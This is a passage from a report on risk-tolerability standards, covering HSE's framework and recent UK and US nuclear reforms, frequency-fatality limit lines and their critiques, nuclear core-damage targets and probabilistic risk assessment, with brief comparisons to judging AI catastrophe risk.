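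A drawback of this condition is that public fear can outweigh a low estimate even when the fear is mistaken. HSE defended it in 1992 by arguing that judgements about tolerable risk are not for experts alone and belong to the people who bear the risk. HSE lists disasters with many deaths and the fear of irreversibly harming future generations among the things that raise concern. An AI catastrophe would involve the first by definition and probably the second, so a low probability would not be enough to make the risk negligible under this condition.

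The last qualification comes from HSE's criticism of pure cost-benefit tests, where it says that society regards some risks as unacceptable because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood of the risk being realised". The 1992 text already allowed a risk to be refused because of its outcome alone. Taken literally, this would rule out any activity with a probability above zero of causing such an outcome, and human extinction would be the obvious candidate.

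HSE's treatment of nuclear power suggests a weaker reading of the remark about extreme consequences. HSE accepted that British reactors had some remote chance of an accident on the scale of Chernobyl, and it licensed them because it judged the probability low enough. It also thought it unreasonable to require a reactor to withstand every imaginable natural event, such as the impact of a large meteorite. An accident at one reactor is far smaller than the death of a tenth of humanity, so these decisions do not settle how HSE would treat a global catastrophe, but they do show that it was willing to weigh the probability of very large disasters. The remark sets no numerical limit and is best read as permission to refuse a risk because of its severity.

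### Changes since 2001

The framework was still in force in 2026, but the government and Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), were changing how the nuclear industry applies it. ONR built its own risk framework on the same idea of tolerability and presents it as a complement to HSE's 2001 text.

The pressure for change came from a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton, whose *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) proposed radical reforms to reduce the cost of nuclear projects without compromising safety. In the UK government's response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers called HSE's framework well respected and said they were not reviewing it, but complained that the nuclear industry had come to interpret it too cautiously. ONR's guidance had set a target of 0.02 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) per year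 for members of the public, although the average person in Britain receives 2.6 from all sources.

That target of 0.02 millisieverts per year matches HSE's floor of one in a million per year, because HSE estimated in 1992 that each millisievert adds 5 in 100,000 to the risk of fatal cancer. By the same calculation, the average dose from all sources carries a risk of about 1.3 in 10,000 per year, slightly above the ceiling for the risk a plant may impose on the public.

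In July 2026 ONR proposed replacing its old targets with "Regulatory Focus Levels", below which inspectors should not ask for further improvements (ONR 2026). For doses to the public in normal operation, the level would be 0.1 millisieverts per year. By HSE's 1992 estimate, that dose carries a risk of 5 in a million, five times HSE's floor of one in a million. HSE's floor would not formally change, but nuclear inspectors would in effect use a higher one.

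ONR planned to publish its final version by the end of 2026, after a government panel advised on how to define terms such as "broadly acceptable" for the nuclear industry. The panel was due to report in June. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days late.

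The test of gross disproportion may also change. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) explains that the UK's highest court called the test an "unjustified gloss" in 2011, and that the taskforce wanted to replace it with simple proportionality. The government instead plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry. If that definition sets a factor lower than the ten that HSE's inspectors use at the ceiling, operators of the riskiest plants would have to spend less on safety.

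## Frequency-fatality curves and limits that tighten with the death toll

Limits on individual risk are not enough for a place such as a supermarket near a chemical plant, an example HSE gave in 1992. Each shopper runs a very small risk, but the shop is full of people, so a major accident would be a disaster. For such cases, regulators estimate how often accidents of different sizes will happen and compare the estimates with a limit that becomes stricter as the number of deaths rises. They usually use a frequency-fatality curve, or F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people.

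### Building a curve from accident scenarios

An analyst begins by listing possible accidents and estimating how often each will happen and how many people it will kill. The table shows an example for an imaginary chemical plant.

| Accident | Deaths | Accidents of this kind per million years | Accidents with at least this many deaths per million years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small fire | 1 | 2,000 | 2,640 |
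| Tank fire | 4 | 500 | 640 |
| Gas explosion | 20 | 100 | 140 |
| Toxic release, wind towards farmland | 60 | 30 | 40 |
| Toxic release, wind towards town | 300 | 10 | 10 |

The last column gives the F-N curve. The analyst fills it in by starting with the worst accident and adding the frequencies upwards. For example, accidents with 60 or more deaths include both kinds of toxic release, so their frequency is 30 + 10 = 40 per million years, or 1 in 25,000 per year. The curve steps down from left to right because accidents with 60 or more deaths can't be more frequent than accidents with 20 or more. Both axes normally use logarithmic scales, with each equal interval marking a tenfold increase.

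Multiplying each accident's deaths by its frequency and adding the results gives 10,800 deaths per million years, or about one death every 93 years. Lewis calls this average the potential loss of life. It equals F(1) + F(2) + F(3) and so on, because an accident with 20 deaths counts once in each of the first 20 terms.

The table has two toxic releases because the same leak can kill very different numbers of people, depending on the wind and the time of day. HSE noted that the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant happened at a weekend, and would have caused many more casualties in working hours. Analysts can't list every possibility, so they use a few scenarios to represent the rest. RIVM's *Toepassingsgebied, uitgangspunten en beperkingen van het Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid en Safeti-NL* (2026), a guide from the Dutch national public health institute, uses three scenarios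 to represent all the ways an ordinary storage tank can fail: the tank bursts at once, empties in ten minutes, or leaks through a hole 10 millimetres wide.

A frequency-fatality curve can require hundreds of estimates. *Risks from the Transport of Explosives* (Williamson, 1992) describes a British study of explosives on roads and railways that divided a representative road route into 28 sections and the cargoes into 11 sizes, which gave 308 pairs of frequencies and death tolls. The analysts used records of twelve wartime V2 rocket attacks to estimate how far away a blast would kill. Only one accident with explosives in transit had caused a death in 40 years, that of a firefighter, so the part of the curve for accidents with 30 or more deaths came from calculation rather than experience.

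### The limit line

Regulators draw a limit on the same graph. The usual formula is:

F(N) = C / N^a

C sets the frequency allowed for accidents with one or more deaths, and *a* sets how quickly the limit tightens. On logarithmic scales the formula gives a straight line with a slope of −*a*. A site meets the limit if its whole curve lies on or below the line.

With a slope of −1, an event that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. Frequency multiplied by deaths is therefore the same at every point on the line, as Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines*. With a slope of −2, an event that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times as rare.

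Slopes in between are possible. Lewis's imaginary firm allows itself one accident every 10 years that kills ten or more people, and one every 300 years that kills 100 or more. The permitted frequency falls thirtyfold when the death toll rises tenfold, so the slope is about −1.5.

The idea of a sloping limit dates from 1967, when F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed one for deciding where to build reactors. Safety assessors at the time commonly asked whether a reactor could withstand the worst accident they considered credible. Farmer objected that no sharp boundary separates credible accidents from incredible ones, and wanted assessors to consider the whole range, from small and frequent to large and rare. His graph plotted frequency against the amount of radioactive iodine released rather than deaths. The frequency he allowed fell faster than the release grew, so his limit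 was already stricter than one with a slope of −1.

### Canvey Island and the British line

Britain's limit comes from a single case, Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where a cluster of oil and gas installations stood close to people's homes. HSE studied whether the installations could cause a major accident. The study led to safety improvements, which HSE calculated had reduced the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 per year. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

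A government advisory committee on dangerous substances later turned that judgement into a limit line. Using HSE's second Canvey report, it set the limit for a local community at 1 in 5,000 per year for an accident with 500 deaths, and drew the line through that point with a slope of −1. It also drew a parallel line at a thousandth of the frequency, below which it considered the risk negligible. Williamson explains that the committee was willing to apply the Canvey result to ports and transport routes because the hazards were similar and the Canvey decision had received close technical and political scrutiny.

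The 2001 limit from HSE for a single major industrial activity is stricter. It keeps the committee's frequency but applies it to accidents with 50 or more deaths instead of 500. HSE cited both Canvey and the committee's endorsement in support of the new limit, without explaining the difference. On a slope of −1 the two limits are:

committee, 1991: F(N) = 0.1 / N

HSE, 2001: F(N) = 0.01 / N

HSE's 2001 text gives only the single point. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) explains that HSE's later guidance for chemical sites extended it into a line with a slope of −1. The guidance called risks above the line "uncomfortably high" and put the boundary of the broadly acceptable region a hundred times lower. An accident with 50 or more deaths would therefore be broadly acceptable at less than 1 in 500,000 per year. The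 imaginary chemical works falls between the two lines at every size of accident, so its owner would have to reduce the risk until it was ALARP.

Stanley and colleagues say that for major accidents the societal limit is likely to be much stricter than the individual limit. Whether it is stricter depends on how many people are exposed. Suppose an accident at a plant would kill all its neighbours. The risk to each neighbour then equals the frequency of the accident, which the individual limit caps at 1 in 10,000 per year. With 50 neighbours, the societal limit is looser, at 1 in 5,000 per year. The two limits are equal with 100 neighbours, and the societal limit is ten times stricter with 1,000.

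HSE said that its limit applied directly only to major industrial installations and might not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. HSE also meant the limit for hazards that society has some choice about, such as a chemical works that keeps operating beside a housing estate.

### The Thames Barrier and a maximum of 1 in 1,000

In 1992, HSE arrived at its maximum of about 1 in 1,000 per year for a major disaster while looking for a way to judge the risk of a large nuclear accident. Ideally, it would have estimated every harm from each possible accident, multiplied each harm by its probability and added up the results. HSE called this sum the total detriment, but there was no agreed way to value different kinds of harm. It therefore looked for comparably serious disasters for which the country had already decided how far to reduce the risk.

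HSE drew on two existing figures. The risk at Canvey had come down to about 1 in 5,000 per year. The designers of the Thames Barrier, which protects London from flooding, had to keep the chance of a freak tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 per year. HSE took the Barrier's figure as the maximum for a risk that society can hardly avoid, and Canvey's as the level to aim for. It added that people might reasonably demand a lower figure where they have more choice, as with nuclear power.

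Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule. The Barrier figure was an engineering specification, which may reflect what was affordable as much as what Londoners would tolerate. HSE also did not tie its 1992 maximum of 1 in 1,000 to a death toll, so that maximum does not tighten for larger disasters as an F-N line does. Extending HSE's 2001 limit with a slope of −1 gives 1 in 50,000 per year for an accident with 500 or more deaths. The 1992 maximum is 50 times looser, although it covers hazards to a whole city or country, while the 2001 limit covers a single site.

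### Dutch, Hong Kong and dam-safety lines

Other regulators have chosen very different lines. The Dutch line for a hazardous site is F(N) = 0.001 / N², with a slope of −2. Hong Kong's guidelines for hazardous installations use F(N) = 0.001 / N up to 1,000 deaths, where the line drops vertically. Accidents with more than 1,000 deaths are unacceptable unless their frequency is below about one in a billion per year. For existing dams, the Australian National Committee on Large Dams used the same line as Hong Kong in its 2003 guidelines, but only up to 100 deaths. Above that toll the limit stayed at 1 in 100,000 per year, because the committee doubted that engineers could credibly assure a much lower risk.

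| Highest tolerable frequency per year | 10 or more deaths | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, HSE point extended | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Australia, existing dams | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hong Kong | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| Netherlands | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion |

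The imaginary chemical works meets the British limit, but its worst accident would happen three times as often as Hong Kong's limit allows and 900 times as often as the Dutch limit allows. Lewis compared several regulators' upper limits, found that they differed by a factor of more than 100, and thought the Dutch one so restrictive that its merits were questionable.

The regulators disagree most about the largest accidents. For a disaster with 5,000 deaths, the Australian limit is still 1 in 100,000 per year. The British line, if extended, gives 1 in 500,000, and the Dutch line 1 in 25 billion. The Australian committee relaxed its limit because nobody could demonstrate a lower risk, whereas Hong Kong made its limit almost absolute to prevent such disasters. Both positions are reasonable, but they lead to opposite conclusions about a hazard that could kill very many people and whose probability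 nobody can measure well.

The Dutch line also extends to frequencies too low for analysts to check. RIVM says risk calculations must include every scenario with a frequency of at least one in a billion per year, because the old decree on hazardous sites used that frequency for accidents with 1,000 or more deaths. The calculations leave out sabotage and terrorism, whose probability is hard to estimate and changes with the political situation. RIVM notes that such an attack has already happened at a Dutch gas station in Ravenstein. At one in a billion per year, sabotage and terrorism could easily be more likely than the causes the calculations include.

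In the Netherlands, the line was a guide value against which authorities compared a site's risk to groups, never a strict legal limit, according to NIPV, the Dutch institute for public safety. Its legal role weakened further when the Environment Act took effect on 1 January 2024, because the law no longer prescribes an F-N curve (NIPV, *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, 2020). Authorities must still take into account the chance that an accident will kill ten or more people. They can use maps of the areas where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people even indoors, or they can still calculate the risk to groups.

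The older approach is still used in some places. The policy rules of Provincie Zuid-Holland (2023), which includes Rotterdam, set a reference value against which officials test the calculated risk. In the explanatory note to its draft *Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid* (2026), the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat still calls weighing group risk an important pillar of policy. The slope of −2 is therefore best read as a benchmark that some Dutch authorities may use, and no longer as a national standard.

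### Whether one large accident is worse than many small ones

The choice of slope depends on how bad a large accident is compared with many small ones. A slope of −1 counts one accident with 100 deaths as equal to 100 accidents with one death each, while a slope of −2 counts it as equal to 10,000 such accidents. Risk specialists call this extra weight aversion to large accidents. The British committee deliberately added none, though Williamson reports that some people questioned whether explosives warranted it.

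The argument against giving extra weight to accidents with many deaths is that doing so can lead to more deaths overall. Suppose a regulator can require one of two equally expensive precautions. The first prevents an accident that would kill 100 people once in 1,000 years, and so saves an average of one life every ten years. The second prevents single deaths that occur once every five years, and so saves twice as many lives. A regulator who used the weighting implied by the Dutch line would choose the first by a wide margin. That choice is arguably unfair to the people who would die one at a time, because it gives their lives less weight.

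Supporters of extra weight reply that deaths are only part of the harm. HSE classed the harm from a major accident as human, monetary or political. Besides the deaths, the country pays for the emergency response, the lost plant and the unusable land, and it suffers shock and disruption to its social and political life. The Chernobyl disaster spread fear far beyond the Soviet Union and deprived the surrounding region of electricity production. Road accidents in Britain killed more than 5,000 people a year when HSE was writing, without comparable disruption. NIPV says that the risk to groups can be understood as a measure of social disruption, and the Dutch ministry's draft lists disruption among the harms its safety policy should prevent.

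This is a good reason to treat a disaster as worse than the same number of separate deaths, but it does not establish a slope of −2. That would require the total harm to rise a hundredfold whenever the number of deaths rises tenfold. Some costs probably grow more slowly. An explosion that kills 20 people can lead to a public inquiry and new laws, and one that kills 200 will not lead to ten times as many. A regulator could also count the same harm twice. HSE's list of human costs includes an adjustment for society's aversion to multiple deaths, but HSE also suggests that this aversion arises partly because large accidents bring the other costs. A regulator who counts disruption separately should therefore give less extra weight to the deaths.

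The argument for a steep slope is stronger when recovery is impossible. Lewis bases his imaginary firm's limits on its survival, because a company that fails after one disaster cannot make up the loss in later years. Most accidents on an F-N graph could ruin a town or a company beyond recovery, but not a country.

### How limit lines can give inconsistent verdicts

A different criticism applies to a line of any slope. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that such lines can lead to unreasonable conclusions and are also inconsistent. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, set out the mathematics. For each number of deaths, divide the site's frequency by the frequency the limit allows. The site's score is the largest of these ratios:

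v = maximum of F(N) / C(N)

Here C(N) is the limit at N deaths. The site passes if *v* is 1 or less. Only the worst point on the curve affects whether it passes.

One odd result is that a site can fail the limit even though its average death toll is lower than that of a site that passes. A site whose only possible accident would kill 100 people, with a frequency of 1.2 in 10,000 per year, exceeds the British limit by 20%. Its average toll is 0.012 deaths a year. A second site can have accidents that kill 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 people, and its curve touches the line at each of these points. It passes, although its average toll is about 0.037 deaths a year, three times that of the first site. Lewis also lists this among the drawbacks of F-N limits, which are hard to use when a curve crosses the line in one place but lies well below it elsewhere.

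The charge of inconsistency is more serious. Evans and Høj combine two systems that are each just tolerable. If the limit for the pair is the sum of the two separate limits, the pair should also be just tolerable. In their example, scaled to the British line, site A has one possible accident, which would kill 10 people and has a frequency of 1 in 1,000 per year. The only possible accident at site B would kill 100 people and has a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year.

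| Yearly frequency | 10 or more deaths | 100 or more deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit for one site | 10 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Site A | 10 in 10,000 | 0 |
| Site B | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Limit for the pair | 20 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Sites A and B together | 11 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Each site alone scores exactly 1. Together they score 0.55 and appear comfortably safe. The combined score is lower because each site uses up its allowance at a different size of accident, and the unused allowance of one covers the other.

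Assessing the sites together can even reverse the verdict. If both accidents became 50% more frequent, each site would score 1.5 and fail, but the pair would score about 0.83 and pass, though the danger to the neighbours would be the same either way. A regulator could refuse to double the limit for the pair, but then the original sites, each just tolerable, would fail if counted as one. That raises the separate problem of how to share a limit among many sites.

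Evans and Verlander would replace the lines with a rule that minimises expected harm. The regulator would give each accident a harm score, multiply it by the accident's frequency and add up the results. Because these totals add, two sites that are each just tolerable are also just tolerable as a pair. If harm is measured in deaths, sites A and B each average 0.01 deaths a year, and together they average 0.02. A regulator who thinks that a disaster with 100 deaths is worse than 100 separate deaths can still give it a higher score, but has to state how much higher.

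Defenders of the lines consider them imperfect. HSE wrote in 2001 that the method had drawbacks but "in the absence of much else" had proved helpful when used sensibly. HSE treats its limits as guidelines, and Lewis suggests that a company can use its line to decide which risks senior managers must examine. Inconsistent results do less damage if crossing the line prompts a closer look instead of an automatic ban.

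Defenders also object that an average does not show how large the accidents are. An average of one death per century could mean one death every 100 years, or a disaster that kills 1,000 people once in 100,000 years. An F-N curve distinguishes the two cases. Lewis knew of no organisation that set an explicit limit on the average alone.

The hardest problem for Evans and Verlander's rule is deciding how much harm to assign to social disruption. HSE's ideal measure, total detriment, was much the same as their expected harm, but HSE gave up on it in 1992 because nobody had agreed how to value the fear, political upheaval and loss of land that follow a disaster. Limiting the frequency of large accidents was a simpler substitute. The lack of agreed values justifies using frequency-fatality lines until better valuations exist, but it does not answer the mathematical objection to them. A steep line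 also implies a judgement about disruption that its designers may never have stated.

For anyone applying an F-N limit to a new hazard, the choice of line is likely to matter more than the inconsistency. In the example of sites A and B, the inconsistency changes the score by a factor of less than two, though the effect could be larger with more sites. The British and Dutch limits differ by a factor of 10,000 at 1,000 deaths, and the gap widens tenfold with every tenfold rise in the death toll. If the lines were extended, they would differ by a factor of 10 million at a million deaths and 10 billion at a billion deaths.

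## Nuclear core-damage frequency targets

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals under which nuclear power should bring individuals "no significant additional risk to life and health". It expressed this as two percentages for people living near a plant. For an average person within a mile, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

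In its everyday work, the NRC mostly uses two targets that concern the reactor rather than the people living near it. Severe damage to the core, which holds the fuel, should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). A large early release, an escape of radioactivity that could kill people nearby before they can leave, should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years.

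### From the health goals to the working targets

An international survey by Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026), in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, gives the yearly risks that correspond to the two percentages. They imply that an American's yearly risk of death is about 5 in 10,000 from accidents and 2 in 1,000 from cancer:

prompt death: 0.0005 × 0.001 = 0.0000005, or 1 in 2 million per year

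fatal cancer: 0.002 × 0.001 = 0.000002, or 1 in 500,000 per year

The background risks date from the 1980s, and *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* notes that nobody has updated them. The limit for prompt death is half HSE's floor of one in a million, and the limit for cancer is twice that floor.

The NRC's staff proposed the target for large early releases in 1997. According to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), they used existing risk studies to find the frequency that would keep a plant within the goal for prompt deaths without being needlessly strict. The individual risk is the frequency of a release multiplied by the chance that it kills a given neighbour, so the two figures fit together if:

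0.00001 × 0.05 = 0.0000005

A plant at the target therefore meets the goal if a large early release would kill no more than about one in 20 people within a mile. The share killed can be far below 100% because the wind carries a release over only part of the surrounding area.

The core-damage target came from proposals made after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. In 1980 the NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed a goal of one large-scale fuel melt per 10,000 reactor-years. The committee doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that the frequency was much lower, given the possibility of earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures. In 1981 an industry group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, proposed the same number because it wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to happen no more than once every several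 decades. At that rate, a fleet of 250 reactors would have one such accident about every 40 years.

The Commission included the core-damage figure in its draft goals, left it out of the final version in 1986, and in 1990 called it a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". The figure is compatible with the health goals. If one core-damage accident in ten leads to a large early release, a core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 gives a release frequency of 1 in 100,000. The advisory committee had recommended that containment, the strong building around the reactor, hold in at least nine core melts out of ten. The cancer goal is met if a core-damage accident gives the average person within ten miles no more than a 2% chance of fatal cancer, which HSE estimated in 1992 to be the effect of a dose of 400 millisieverts.

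| Event | US target |
| --- | --- |
| Severe core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| Large early release | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
| Fatal cancer, average person within ten miles | 1 in 500,000 per year |
| Prompt death, average person within a mile | 1 in 2 million per year |

The most familiar of these figures, 1 in 10,000, is also the least strict, and it refers to reactor damage rather than deaths. The Three Mile Island accident met the definition of core damage but caused no immediate deaths. Anyone who uses a nuclear figure to judge another hazard, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has done for AI, needs to specify which event it refers to.

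### Why a stand-in replaced the health goals

Analysts estimate these frequencies by probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates how often accidents will happen from the failure rates of parts, people and safeguards. A Level 1 assessment estimates the frequency of core damage, Level 2 adds the release of radioactivity, and Level 3 adds the harm to people. Only Level 3 can test a plant directly against the health goals, but it is the most uncertain because the number of deaths depends on factors such as the weather and how quickly people evacuate. The advisory committee concluded in 1996 that it was impractical to rely on the health goals alone for routine decisions about individual plants. Limits on core damage and early releases focused attention on things engineers could change, while still giving assurance that a plant met the health goals. Capability thresholds for AI, which trigger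 safeguards when a model reaches a stated level of ability, are similar stand-ins.

A stand-in target can be much stricter than the goal it represents without anyone noticing. The 1986 policy also suggested that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define the term. The NRC's staff spent several years looking for a definition. In 1990 the Commission thought this guideline was within a factor of ten of the health goals. By 1993 the staff had found that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals, and the Commission allowed them to stop looking.

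The stand-ins also have the same gaps as the goals. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 draft goals because it saw no basis for measuring the risk. Neither health goal depends on how many people live near a plant, so both limit individual risk, unlike an F-N line. The advisory committee's 1980 proposal had included limits on total deaths, with slightly more weight for accidents that killed many people at once, but the Commission did not adopt them as numerical limits. The Commission also has no goal for contaminated land. Its staff pointed out in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown such contamination could be a major cost to society. When the question came up again after the 2011 Fukushima accident, the Commission decided in 2013 only to improve its guidance on counting economic costs.

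The NRC uses the targets to help decide which changes to make, not as legal limits. For example, the owner of a plant with an estimated core-damage frequency above 1 in 10,000 should propose only changes that do not increase it. A US plant must provide "adequate protection", which the NRC presumes it does if it complies with NRC regulations. In 1990, the Commission thought risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards.

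### Targets in other countries

Many regulators set the same core-damage target as the NRC for existing reactors and a target ten times stricter for new ones. The table shows some of the figures Gordon and colleagues collected, all per reactor-year. Some are firm limits and others are objectives.

| Country | Core damage, existing reactors | Core damage, new reactors | Large release, existing reactors | Large release, new reactors |
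| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| China, Hungary, South Korea | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| Canada | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Finland | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 million |

India and the Netherlands limit core damage to one in a million even for existing plants, while the regulators of Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical targets. In 1990 the NRC considered a stricter figure for new designs. American manufacturers had already adopted 1 in 100,000 as a design goal, and the Commission praised them but declined to require it.

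The release figures are harder to compare because countries define a large release differently. The US and South Korean figures in the table cover only early releases. Finland counts any release of more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, a radioactive material that contaminates land for decades. Fukushima released roughly a hundred times that amount. Hungary defines a large release without giving a quantity.

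Britain states its targets in terms of releases, doses and deaths rather than core damage. In 1992 HSE wanted the frequency of large releases reduced, so far as reasonably practicable, to no more than one in 10 million reactor-years. It counted releases far smaller than Chernobyl's as large. The objective was one in a million for smaller accidents that would give the most exposed person a dose of 1,000 millisieverts or more.

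ONR, which now regulates British nuclear sites, also has a target for accidents that kill 100 or more people. New sites should keep the frequency of such accidents below 1 in 100,000 per year, and inspectors generally stop asking for improvements once it is below 1 in 10 million. The upper figure is ten times stricter than HSE's line for major industrial sites when that line is extended to 100 deaths. The lower figure equals the Dutch line at 100 deaths, which the Dutch nuclear regulator also applies to reactors. ONR's figures were current in July 2026, when it proposed replacing its targets with Regulatory Focus Levels.

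### What US reforms have changed

The American reforms of 2025 and 2026 have changed the rules around the targets more than the targets themselves. The NRC had not revised its 1986 policy by August 2025, and the 2026 survey by Gordon and colleagues still lists the same figures for core damage and early releases.

The biggest change for new plants is Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules that, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, took effect on 29 April 2026. Applicants must choose a measure of the plant's overall risk and a target for it. In its replies to public comments, NRC (2026) describes the 1986 health goals as one acceptable choice and lets applicants propose others. It rejected one request to write the goals into the rule and another to drop them for designs whose worst accidents would give only a small dose at the site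 boundary. This flexibility partly reverses the move to stand-ins such as core-damage frequency, because a core-damage target suits conventional reactors but makes little sense for a design whose fuel is already liquid. Two new American plants might also be judged by different measures of risk.

Other reforms affect how reliable the calculated numbers are. In Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, President Trump told the NRC to reconsider its assumption that cancer risk rises in a straight line with radiation dose, according to the NRC's rulemaking plans. If the agency dropped the assumption, the calculated number of cancers from small doses could fall, and a plant could meet the same 0.1% goal with larger releases. In July 2026 the NRC also proposed to stop requiring operators to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", the American counterpart of ALARP. Its chairman said this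 did not lower the safety standard, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement*.

The NRC's new oversight rules cut the resources for safety inspections of existing large reactors by about 38%, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). In November the NRC also narrowed the reviews by the advisory committee that had drafted the first safety goals, to focus them on novel designs and significant safety issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). A calculated accident frequency assumes that the owner maintains and operates the plant properly. Fewer inspections leave the calculation unchanged but give less reason to believe that assumption.

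### How probabilistic risk assessment works

HSE explains the method in its 1992 text. Analysts list everything they can think of that could start an accident, such as a broken pump or an operator's mistake. For each starting event, they draw a tree of what could happen next, with a branch wherever a safeguard might work or fail. The trees for one plant design contain many thousands of sequences of events. The analysts estimate the probability of each branch, mainly from the record of similar equipment, and multiply the probabilities along each sequence.

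HSE gives a simplified example. Suppose that the main pumps supplying water to a reactor's boilers fail about once in 100 years. The reactor could then overheat, so its instruments should detect the failure and shut it down. Experience, experiments and analysis suggest that the shutdown system fails about once in every 100,000 times it is needed. The chance that both fail in a given year is:

1/100 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000

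HSE's assessors would consider a combined frequency of 1 in 10 million per year remote enough to need no further precautions, unless something that disabled the pumps could also affect the shutdown system. Multiplying the frequency of pump failure by the probability of shutdown failure is valid only if the failures are independent. If one pump failure in 1,000 came from a fire that also destroyed the shutdown controls, the combined frequency would be about 1 in 100,000 per year, or 100 times the original estimate.

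Assessors look for such connections and make designers remove them. In a less serious sequence, the pumps fail and the reactor shuts down correctly, but the emergency water supply fails to remove the heat that the fuel still gives off. If that is too likely, the assessor can require a second emergency system. A power cut could disable both systems if they both run on electricity, so the assessor may also want one of them to run on steam.

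The core-damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all sequences that end in core damage. HSE capped each sequence as well as the total. For an accident with a dose of 1,000 millisieverts, the cap on each sequence was 1 in 10 million per year, so ten sequences at that cap would reach the overall objective of 1 in a million per year.

Some inputs are much weaker than others. Analysts can estimate how often operators make mistakes from experiments or from similar tasks elsewhere. The frequency of large earthquakes is harder to estimate, especially in Britain, which has had few significant ones. HSE thought that one failure in 10,000 uses was the lowest rate anyone could justifiably claim for safety software, because complex programs can contain hidden design faults and no one can test every combination of inputs. That difficulty is relevant to whether anyone could assess AI in this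 way.

HSE warned readers not to take a result such as one in a million literally, because the analysts could have overlooked something. Such a result meant that the chance was about a hundred times lower than risks people can judge from experience, such as dying in a road accident.

### Calculated risk and the accident record

Commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. Accidents at three plants have severely damaged five cores: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Several early reactors also melted some of their fuel in smaller accidents, which would raise the count. Without them, the record is:

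5 damaged cores / 20,000 reactor-years = 1 in 4,000

3 accidents / 20,000 reactor-years = 1 in about 6,700

Both rates are higher than the common target of 1 in 10,000, but the difference could be due to chance. If every reactor had exactly met the target, the expected number of accidents would be two, with about a one in three chance of three or more. The world has a little over 400 reactors, so even if all of them met the target, one would suffer core damage about every 25 years on average.

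The record is much harder to reconcile with an average frequency of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. That rate would produce 0.2 accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, and the chance of three or more would be about 1 in 900. Chernobyl could be excluded because its Soviet design lacked the containment building of most Western reactors and its safety standards were different. Even then, the chance of two or more accidents would be about 1 in 60. The average core-damage frequency of past reactors was therefore very probably higher than 1 in 100,000, the level many regulators now set for new plants.

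Fukushima shows that a risk assessment can be wrong even if its failure rates for individual parts are right. A tsunami flooded the power supplies that several reactors needed for cooling, so safeguards that looked independent failed together. In 1992 HSE had named "a massive inrush of seas" as an event whose probability and consequences were especially uncertain. The accident also exposed a weakness in measuring risk per reactor, because a target for one core does not limit the chance of losing three at once. Gordon and colleagues list the combined risk of several reactors on one site among the problems regulators are still working on.

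Critics had other reasons to think the estimates were too low. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) called American plant calculations "overly optimistic", partly because they covered only the core, not the pools where plants store used fuel. It also complained that the NRC set no minimum standards for the calculations. According to the NRC's own history, the assessments most plants had completed by 1995 varied in quality. Some countries, including Switzerland and the Czech Republic, now count damage in the fuel pools as well.

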